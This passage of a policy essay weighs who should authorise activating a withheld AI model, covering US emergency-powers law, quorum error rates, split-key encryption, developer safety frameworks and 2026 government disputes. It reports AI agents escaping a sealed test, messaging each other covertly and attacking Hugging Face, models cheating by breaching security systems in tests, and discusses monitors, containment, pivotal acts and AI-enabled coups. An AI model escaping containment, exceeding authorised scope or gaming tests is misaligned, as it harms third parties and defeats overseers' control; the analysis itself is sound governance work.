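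This argument is strongest against Ackerman's first vote, which he himself expects the government to win whatever the merits. It is weaker against the later votes, when people are less frightened and know more about what happened. It also applies less well to AI. Posner and Vermeule would defer to the executive largely because it is the best informed, but in the hospital case the developer knows most about the model and the hospitals know most about their own equipment. If authority should go to whoever knows most, the developer has a better claim than the president, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer.

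### The National Emergencies Act in practice

The United States has had an expiry rule for emergencies for fifty years. In the 1970s a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including President Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. According to Little, writing for History.com, these findings led Congress to pass the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, the president must announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress kept the power to end an emergency sooner. According to testimony from the Niskanen Center, any member of either house could bring a resolution to the floor to end one, and the resolution did not need the president's signature.

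The Supreme Court removed this check in 1983, when it ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress could not use such "legislative vetoes". To end an emergency, Congress must now pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto "effectively insurmountable". The president can therefore declare the emergency, use the powers and decide each year whether to keep them, which breaks Rossiter's rules for both beginning and ending emergency powers.

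Goitein told Connecticut Public (2025) that the Act also contains no definition of an emergency and no substantive criteria for one, although a declaration unlocks a long list of powers in other laws. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* puts the number of these powers at about 150.

Congress has rarely managed to end an emergency. POGO, an American watchdog group, finds that Congress has effectively ended only one since 1976. That was the COVID-19 emergency, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes that Congress passed the resolution to end it despite President Biden's opposition. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but Trump vetoed both resolutions.

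At least 45 emergencies were in force on 24 June 2026, according to a count of the entries in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a slightly higher number. The exact total is unclear because the government has neither renewed nor formally ended some old declarations. One of these, from 2020, dealt with the security of the electricity grid. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a new emergency on the same subject on 26 August.

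The oldest emergency still in force dates from November 1979 and concerns Iranian government property. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports the latest renewal of the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The article also quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on the sanctions programme that grew out of a companion order. She wrote that nobody decided to make it permanent, but officials thought it unthinkable to let the authority lapse. Permission to use an AI system could persist in a similar way. If hospitals came to depend on the system for protection, withdrawing permission would look like creating a new emergency, and each renewal would be easier to justify than the last.

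Presidents have also begun to declare emergencies more often. According to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review, presidents declared about seven in each four-year term from 1981 to the start of Trump's second term, while Trump declared that many in his first month back in office. One was a national energy emergency, based on a claimed shortage of supply. Diamond argues that this was a pretext, because the same administration was blocking wind power. Grist's *Trump vowed to stop an 'energy emergency'* reports that the Energy Department used the declaration to keep old coal plants open, and that one plant in Michigan cost ratepayers almost $300 million on net. Diamond works for an environmental law centre and opposes these policies, but blocking wind power during a claimed shortage is hard to explain if electricity supply was the only concern.

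Several bills would move the American system closer to Ackerman's. Under one introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, an emergency would end after 20 days of congressional sittings unless both houses approved it. A draft of the ARTICLE ONE Act from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also require a joint resolution for each renewal. Neither bill requires the rising majorities in Ackerman's model. When an earlier version of the ARTICLE ONE Act was under discussion, the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations, though there might be fewer of them or they might be shorter, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

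### Courts and the limits of a mandate

American courts are more willing to rule on what an emergency permits than on whether one exists. Diamond explains that judges often treat the declaration as a "political question" outside their competence. But they check whether a statute authorises what the president did under it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In 2023 it struck down President Biden's cancellation of student debt and, in February 2026, the global tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency economic law. Lower courts have sometimes gone further and examined the facts. One federal judge blocked Trump from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon because his assessment of the situation was "simply untethered to facts".

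These cases are evidence against Posner and Vermeule's description of current practice, but not against their view of what courts should do. They also suggest that a law on activating AI should name the networks the system may enter and the actions it may take, so that a judge can compare those limits with what happened. If the law said only that the government may activate a system in an emergency, a judge might have little to enforce. Review would still come late. Trump announced his main worldwide tariffs in April 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled more than ten months later. A ruling that late might help a hospital recover its losses from an AI activation, but it would not stop the system while it was running.

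Some of the best evidence from outside the United States comes from the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who compared emergency provisions around the world in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022). About nine in ten constitutions contain such provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, the opposite of what they had expected. They also found that human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They think the most plausible explanation for the deaths is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

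The finding counts against the view that a stronger executive automatically makes people safer. But it is a correlation, and governments that write themselves strong emergency powers may be worse at disaster relief for other reasons. Unlike an attacker, earthquakes and floods don't adapt to the response. The finding is better evidence about the danger of abuse than about how quickly a government could stop an AI attack.

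### How many must agree

Suppose that three people hold keys to an AI system, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of voting to activate it when there is no emergency and a 10 per cent chance of voting against activation when there is one. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely.

Suppose three institutions each judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If any one of them may activate the system, it stays off in a false alarm only when all three judge correctly. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, so the chance of false activation is 27.1 per cent. They miss a real emergency only when all three are wrong, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If all three must agree to activate it, the chance of false activation falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance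 of missing a real emergency rises to 27.1 per cent. If two of the three are enough, the chance of either error is 2.8 per cent, which is the chance that exactly two are wrong (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent) plus the chance that all three are (0.1 per cent).

| Rule | False activation | Missed activation |
|---|---|---|
| One key holder decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three may activate | 27.1% | 0.1% |
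| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the same trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with what they called a polyarchy, in which any one of several decision-makers can approve it. The polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Which structure does better depends on how many of the proposals are good and how serious each kind of mistake is. A rule that lets any one key holder activate an AI system creates a polyarchy, and it is exposed to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group tends to act for everyone.

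The invented company has 100 alarms a year, ten of them real. If any one of the three key holders may act, the company activates the system needlessly about 24 times a year and almost never misses an attack. If all three must agree, it almost never activates needlessly but misses nearly three of the ten attacks. If two of the three must agree, it activates needlessly two or three times a year and misses one attack every three or four years. If a missed attack is nine times as harmful as a needless activation, requiring two causes about a fifth of the expected harm of requiring either one or all three. A single decision-maker also does better than those two rules. On these figures, the company should let any one key holder activate the system only if a missed attack is more than 81 times as harmful as a needless activation. It should require all three only if a missed attack is less harmful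 than a needless activation.

Real key holders would probably not be independent, because they would hear the same briefing. In the extreme case, all three believe it. If the briefing is wrong 10 per cent of the time, every rule in the table gives 10 per cent false activations and 10 per cent missed ones, and the extra signatures only add delay.

A partly shared source of information also makes errors much more likely. Suppose that each person still errs 10 per cent of the time, but half of those errors come from a briefing that misleads everyone at once. If two of three must agree, the error rate rises from 2.8 to about 5.8 per cent. If all three must agree, the rate of false activations rises from 0.1 to about 5 per cent, and adding more key holders who read the same briefing could not reduce it below that level.

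The key holders for an AI reserve might all rely on the same source of information, such as the developer's analysts, one monitoring company or the held-back model itself. Ackerman's opposition committees address a similar weakness, and an AI rule could go further by giving at least one key holder a separate technical team with direct access to the affected machines. Each key holder could also record a judgement before hearing the others'. The choice of key holders matters as much, because two officials whom the president can dismiss, such as those who would certify a nuclear order under Betts and Waxman's proposal, are less likely to disagree with the president than a judge or an opposition legislator would be.

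### Splitting the key to a model

An engineer who already has the model can ignore a written quorum rule, but cryptography can help enforce it. The owner encrypts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and splits the decryption key among several people. *How to Share a Secret* (1979), by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, describes a way to split the key.

Suppose, for example, that the key is the number 7. The owner picks another number at random, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The three key holders receive the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19) respectively. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key, which is the value of y where x is 0. One point is not enough, because a line can be drawn through it to every possible key. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that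 a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require three or more shares, the owner uses a curve instead of a line.

One share might go to the company, another to a court and a third to an official chosen by the legislature. If any two shares were enough to open the model, it could still be opened when one share was lost or one key holder was out of reach, but neither the company nor the government could open it alone.

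However, the split key controls only the first decryption of an encrypted copy. After two holders combine their shares, the machine running the model ordinarily has the decrypted weights in its memory, and its operator may be able to copy them. The key also unlocks the whole model, so holders who approve its use to defend one hospital cannot rely on the key to prevent its use to attack a foreign network. The key would offer little protection while the company kept unencrypted copies for its own work, and it would no longer matter if the company later trained a better model and left it outside the arrangement.

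Other controls would have to enforce the mandate. The hospitals could issue credentials that work only for named actions on named machines, so that the model could isolate a computer but not turn off a ventilator. These credentials would restrict the model to its task, as Rome restricted its dictators, more reliably than an instruction in the model's prompt would.

### When the permission runs out

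A running program does not stop just because the legal authority for its use has expired. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and presidents have continued to renew it since. A similar lapse would be more serious with an AI system, which would continue to scan machines and change settings until someone removed its access or turned it off.

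The owner can build part of the deadline into the computers that run the model. They could require a new signed permission every hour and shut the model down if none arrived. The hospitals' credentials could expire at the same time. The key holders would then have to act to keep the system running, whereas under the National Emergencies Act Congress has to act to make the president stop.

The hourly signature works only on computers that check for it. If the model, or someone with access to it, had copied the weights to a machine that doesn't check, that copy could keep running without the signature. The danger is greatest for software designed to spread, like Vermeer's hunter/killer AI. A legal power to order a shutdown, like the one proposed in California, has a similar limit because the order can reach only the people who control the machines.

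The system might also have created accounts, installed monitoring programs or started automated tasks that would continue after every copy was stopped. A proper recall would include finding and removing these, changing the passwords the system had seen, and checking its alterations against a record it could not edit. Someone other than the operator should confirm that this work was complete.

If permission expires automatically, the AI may be inactive while it is still needed. An attacker who knew the deadline might wait for it, or cut off the key holders so that they could not renew the permission. Germany's constitution allows a smaller joint committee to act when parliament cannot meet, and an AI rule could similarly name substitutes for the key holders. The shutdown also needs planning, because a model that loses access halfway through repairing a hospital server may leave it worse than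 before. Permission to start new actions should therefore end first, with a short time allowed for staff to take over unfinished ones.

The number of people needed to stop the system can differ from the number needed to start it. If two of three key holders must agree to activate it but any one can halt it, a key holder who has doubts does not have to persuade anyone while the damage spreads. But an attacker who deceives or threatens one key holder can then switch off the defence. One way to limit this risk is to make a single holder's halt temporary, lasting perhaps an hour, and let the other two restart the system only after they have looked at the objection.

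## The developer decides: company safety frameworks and their record

The company in the hospital case could start its model before any minister or legislator had heard of the attack. Developers already make most decisions of this kind about their own models. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published frameworks that set out what they must establish about a model before it goes into use, and who approves its use. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld valuable models from the public for safety reasons. That year, models from both companies also broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had decided they should.

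### The case for the developer

A developer has usually tested its model for months, so it knows better than any official what the model can do and how it tends to fail. A head of government would have to rely on the developer's briefing and might do little more than delay a technical decision.

Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes one case. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the most dangerous level of cyber capability in the company's rules. The next day it announced this and paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. No law seems to have required OpenAI to consult anyone. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company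 had told the administration voluntarily.

Company authority would also keep a powerful tool away from a government that might abuse it. A government already controls the police, the army and the prosecutors. If it could also activate the strongest AI systems, it might use an emergency to deploy them against journalists or political opponents. A company that can refuse is one of the few bodies able to prevent that. Several companies have models of similar strength, so leaving the decision to them would concentrate power less than giving it to one head of government.

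These arguments are strongest when a company runs a model on its own machines or gives it to defenders who have asked for it, and much weaker when the model has to enter someone else's network. Entering a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, even with good intentions, so the company would still need the hospitals' consent or a legal order.

### Who signs off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems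 without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Before OpenAI deploys a covered model, its staff test the model and summarise the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which explains how severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reads the reports and recommends whether to deploy the model. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

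The advisory group has little power of its own. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it. In this respect, the chief executive's authority resembles the US president's authority over nuclear weapons, except that the board can overrule the chief executive.

OpenAI (2025) says in an update on its voluntary commitments that the board committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI, until then controlled by a nonprofit, became a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of that change, describes the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached to it. Under those conditions, the committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require the company to reduce risks, even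 by halting a release. In safety decisions, the company's directors may consider only its mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

To approve a model that has crossed a threshold, OpenAI must find that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI system that shut down one hospital's ventilators would do far less harm than that. A framework written to prevent catastrophes may therefore offer little guidance on the most likely false activations.

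The framework also covers only whether a model is safe enough to deploy, not whether an emergency could justify deploying a model that fails this test, which is the main question about a held-back system. Its fast track for urgent cases speeds up the advisory group's review of a rapidly growing risk but does not lower the standard. The closest thing to an exception lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If the company in the hospital case had adopted the same rules and was holding its model back because the safeguards were inadequate, activating the model would break those rules.

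Anthropic gives its board a less direct role. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model was safe enough to deploy. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment, but didn't need approval from either. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular Risk Reports and, partly because of competition, weakened an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short.

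The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case for models that reach a critical level of capability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. One of the company's governance bodies must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. The framework does not assign this decision to a named officer, so outsiders would find it harder to hold one person responsible than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

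OpenAI has changed its practice since August 2026. It promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework* in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Not For Private Gain complained in September that the framework had not changed since April 2025, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year and to update it before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a new sequence in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. It adds that the advisory group "may" review these findings, with oversight from the board committee.

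### Models kept from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. According to R&D World, the model found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws for the first partners, who included Microsoft, Apple and Google. Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. The Mozilla figure is more informative than the total because it counts repaired flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations to the project in June.

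Glasswing is the best evidence in favour of company authority. Anthropic partially activated a dangerous model for defenders before most attackers had anything comparable. It also alone chose those defenders, and the first partners were mostly large technology companies and banks. A regional hospital would have benefited when Microsoft or Mozilla repaired software it used, but could not have used the model to check its own equipment.

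The release of Astra tested OpenAI's rules more directly. The *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI will halt development of any model that becomes Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After the announcement of 7 August, OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met its new controls. It had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after some of its models broke into another company's systems in July. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

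OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cyber security work, and planned to extend this access later to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. The public model should refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring software can stop it mid-task. These safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

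OpenAI supported the release with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, the models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. About one trick request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI was relying on its other safeguards to catch them.

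Critics disagree about how much credit OpenAI deserves. Not For Private Gain accepts that the company paused some work because of its framework, but objects that it improvised the safeguards for a Critical model instead of writing them down beforehand. The complaint is fair, because the company decided what the standard required during the same weeks it wanted to release the model. It released Astra to the public only 27 days after warning that the model might be Critical.

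OpenAI's handling of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence of restraint. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of one it was holding back until it could meet its safety standards. The decision was probably more than a procedure followed for show, but OpenAI could reverse it without anyone else's permission.

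### Systems that nobody activated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence of events from what OpenAI and others disclosed.

- On 12 May agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began to exchange messages inside its systems. A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance.
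- On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber security test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
- Over the weekend of 11 July about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack, which involved more than 17,000 separate actions. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories.
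- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had taken about a week to realise this, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has since deactivated the unreleased model.

Other developers had similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. According to Not For Private Gain, Meta's models also gained access to another organisation's systems after someone accidentally left them in an unsealed environment. The group considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of these.

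No one at these companies had decided to activate a system against a real target. The agents escaped containment on their own, so the "never" requirement of nuclear command failed without a rogue officer or a stolen code. A quorum rule would not have prevented the attack, since nobody would have asked the key holders for permission. Rules about who may activate a system are therefore useful only if its owner can keep it contained.

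The incident also weakens the claim that developers know their systems best. OpenAI's staff knew a great deal about the models' capabilities but much less about what the models were doing, and the victim detected the attack before they did. In the hospital case, too, the intruder might be the company's own model. The company would then have to decide whether to send a second model after the first, and it would have a strong motive to blame someone else.

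Besides pausing training, OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access and extended its monitoring to every test in which a capable model uses tools. Monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the models. If staff receive an alert that a model may have broken a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. A similar default would suit a system activated in an emergency, although stopping a defensive system during an attack may cause harm that stopping a test would not.

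Some evidence suggests that the new monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the live internet again. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is stronger evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had built the system after studying the July attack. But the model still reached the internet, so the improvement was more in detection than in containment.

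### When internal use escapes the rules

Many safety rules apply when a company releases a model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, mainly covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* is broader and includes important agents that only employees use. However, it is largely a voluntary commitment, whereas breaching the *Frontier Governance Framework* can lead to penalties under California's law.

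The public version of a model may also have safeguards that the version staff use lacks. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the original tests ran without them. The company also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had concentrated this monitoring on work it considered riskier and did not run it on these tests.

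Testing a model for dangerous capabilities makes this problem hard to avoid. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for tests on a version that has the best available tools and almost never refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might be able to create one. This is good practice for measuring danger, but it means a company may run its model in its least restrained form before anyone has decided whether it is safe to release.

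An activation rule should therefore depend on what a system can reach and do, whoever is using it. If engineers give a held-back model credentials, tools and a possible route to the internet, they have allowed it to act more widely, even if they call the exercise a test. Google DeepMind's framework moved in this direction in 2025 by extending safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research. The reviews OpenAI described in November also cover employee use. The remaining difficulty is the research stage, because a company has to run a model to complete a safety review of its behaviour.

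### Legitimacy and conflicts of interest

If the company's model damaged a hospital, patients would bear much of the harm, though they have no vote on who runs the company. The remedies a developer might cite, customers leaving and courts awarding damages, do not help people who never chose the product and were in intensive care when it failed. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument in a different context. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports the company as saying that whether to build AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". If the public should have a say in creating such a system, it should probably also have a say in activating a dangerous one.

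A developer's financial interests could also bias its decision either way, because activation might bring customers and a failure might bring lawsuits. OpenAI's board committee exists partly to remove this bias, but Not For Private Gain doubts that it is independent enough. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. Two recently appointed directors run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff to investigate what the company tells it.

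Not For Private Gain, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public. The two delays Kolter described are evidence that the committee is willing to use its powers, but they do not show that it learns about problems in time. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. The Financial Times also reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team still exists.

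A more extreme concern is that people inside a company could use its AI to take political power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need those people's cooperation.

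Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that a government or army later adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyber attack. They recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, outside checks for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to advanced AI so that no group has a monopoly.

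Exclusive access is a particular problem for a reserve, because withholding a system from everyone else can create that exclusivity. Wider access under programmes such as Glasswing would reduce the monopoly but would also give more people a chance to misuse the model. *AI-Enabled Coups* applies its argument to heads of state as well as company executives, so the fear of an abusive government is a reason to divide the authority rather than simply give it to a company. The argument concerns systems more capable than any that companies have described so far, and no such coup has taken place.

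### The dispute over pivotal acts

A developer might also treat the existence of other AI developers as the emergency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, popularised the term "pivotal act" for a single action that decisively improves humanity's prospects. In AI discussions, it usually means using one powerful system to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that run large AI models. He uses it to illustrate how powerful the system would need to be, and says he would not actually do this.

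The reasoning starts from the claim that several groups will, within a short time of one another, become able to build AI that could kill everyone. A careful group can't prevent this by holding back, because a careless one will go ahead. If governments don't act in time, the first group with a powerful system it can control has to use it. On this view, leaving the system in reserve would be the worst kind of missed activation.

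Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued against such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He thinks they do harm long before anyone can carry them out. If a company intends to disable its competitors' computers, other companies and governments have good reason to fear it, race against it and withhold cooperation. The intention can also damage trust inside the company, because its staff would be working towards using force on outsiders. Critch also questions the assumption that one group must act alone. A developer with such an advanced system could instead use it to demonstrate the danger and help others agree on controls, which might then have public support.

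Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubts that demonstrations would be enough. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he points out that governments had not banned risky research on viruses even after the COVID-19 pandemic. His doubt about how quickly governments learn is reasonable, but it does not address Critch's point about fear. A government that expected a company to disable its computers might seize or attack the company first. Critch's argument also implies a general limit on company authority. A company can defend stopping an attack on a hospital that has asked for help, but it cannot defend disabling the lawful property of people who have attacked nobody in the same way.

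### The White House Accord

The American government responded to the events of 2026 in part by asking the companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord's four layers of control.

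- Internal controls monitor models in training and in use, and are meant to prevent them from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of each company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but they are not legally binding. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory system, although its text leaves room for governments to write the measures into law later. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise competition-law problems and notes that plaintiffs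 have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December to agree on dates, which Reuters lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for the controls in place and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

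The accord is aimed more at the type of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack than at deliberate activation. Its four layers check whether a company keeps its models under control, but they do not settle who may use a held-back model in an emergency. The company also keeps the final decision, because an auditor who found a serious fault could report it to the board committee but could not stop the model under the accord. OpenAI already had internal safety staff and a board committee in July, so the external auditor is the part most likely to make a difference, provided the company gives it access to internal tests as well as products.

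## The government decides over the developer: the American disputes of 2026

The White House Accord left the final decision with the companies, but the US government had already made such a decision for one company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models it had released three days earlier, and the company ended up withdrawing both models for all users. By July officials were reportedly choosing which organisations could use the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress had passed no law setting out when officials could do either. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic accept military uses that the company had refused.

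### The case for state control

A government has a duty to protect the public from attack, and no company has a comparable one. In the hospital case, the developer answers to its customers and shareholders. A patient on a ventilator may be neither, but the government is still responsible for that patient's safety. With the right statute, the government could also order a hospital to admit outside defenders and shield the developer's engineers from prosecution, which the developer cannot do for itself.

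Governments also hold intelligence that companies lack. The company's analysts see the intruder on a few networks, while an intelligence agency might know that the same intruder had reached an ally's power grid or that a foreign state was behind it. Diplomats could then warn that state not to mistake the defence for an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses. Early access to such a model gives agencies time to learn how an attacker might abuse it. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with little human input.

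Voters can also remove a government that decides badly. In November 2026 American voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The events of 2026 only partly support these arguments. The warning that led to the June order came from researchers at Amazon, not from an intelligence agency. The election came five months after the order and left the president in office, so it could influence later policy but not correct a decision officials made in an afternoon.

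### Three different powers

A government may have power over a developer in one respect and not in another.

| Power | In the hospital case | Nearest American example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To block a release | Forbid the company to run its model on anyone else's network | The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline |
| To choose who gets access | Decide which hospitals may use the model first | The approval of partners for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 |
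| To compel a use | Make an unwilling company run the model for the hospitals | The Pentagon's attempt to obtain Claude for all lawful purposes |

A government that blocks a model can prevent a false activation, but it can also cause a missed one. Choosing who gets access works only if the developer is willing to supply the model. If the developer has decided to keep it in reserve, the government needs the power to compel the developer to supply it.

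### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a procedure for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

1. Agencies develop a classified test of those capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has crossed it and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
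3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

Developers can decline to take part. Section 3 of the order also provides that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. This only prevents officials from using section 3 as the basis for a licensing system. Section 5 preserves whatever powers other laws already give to government departments, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue officials merely for departing from it.

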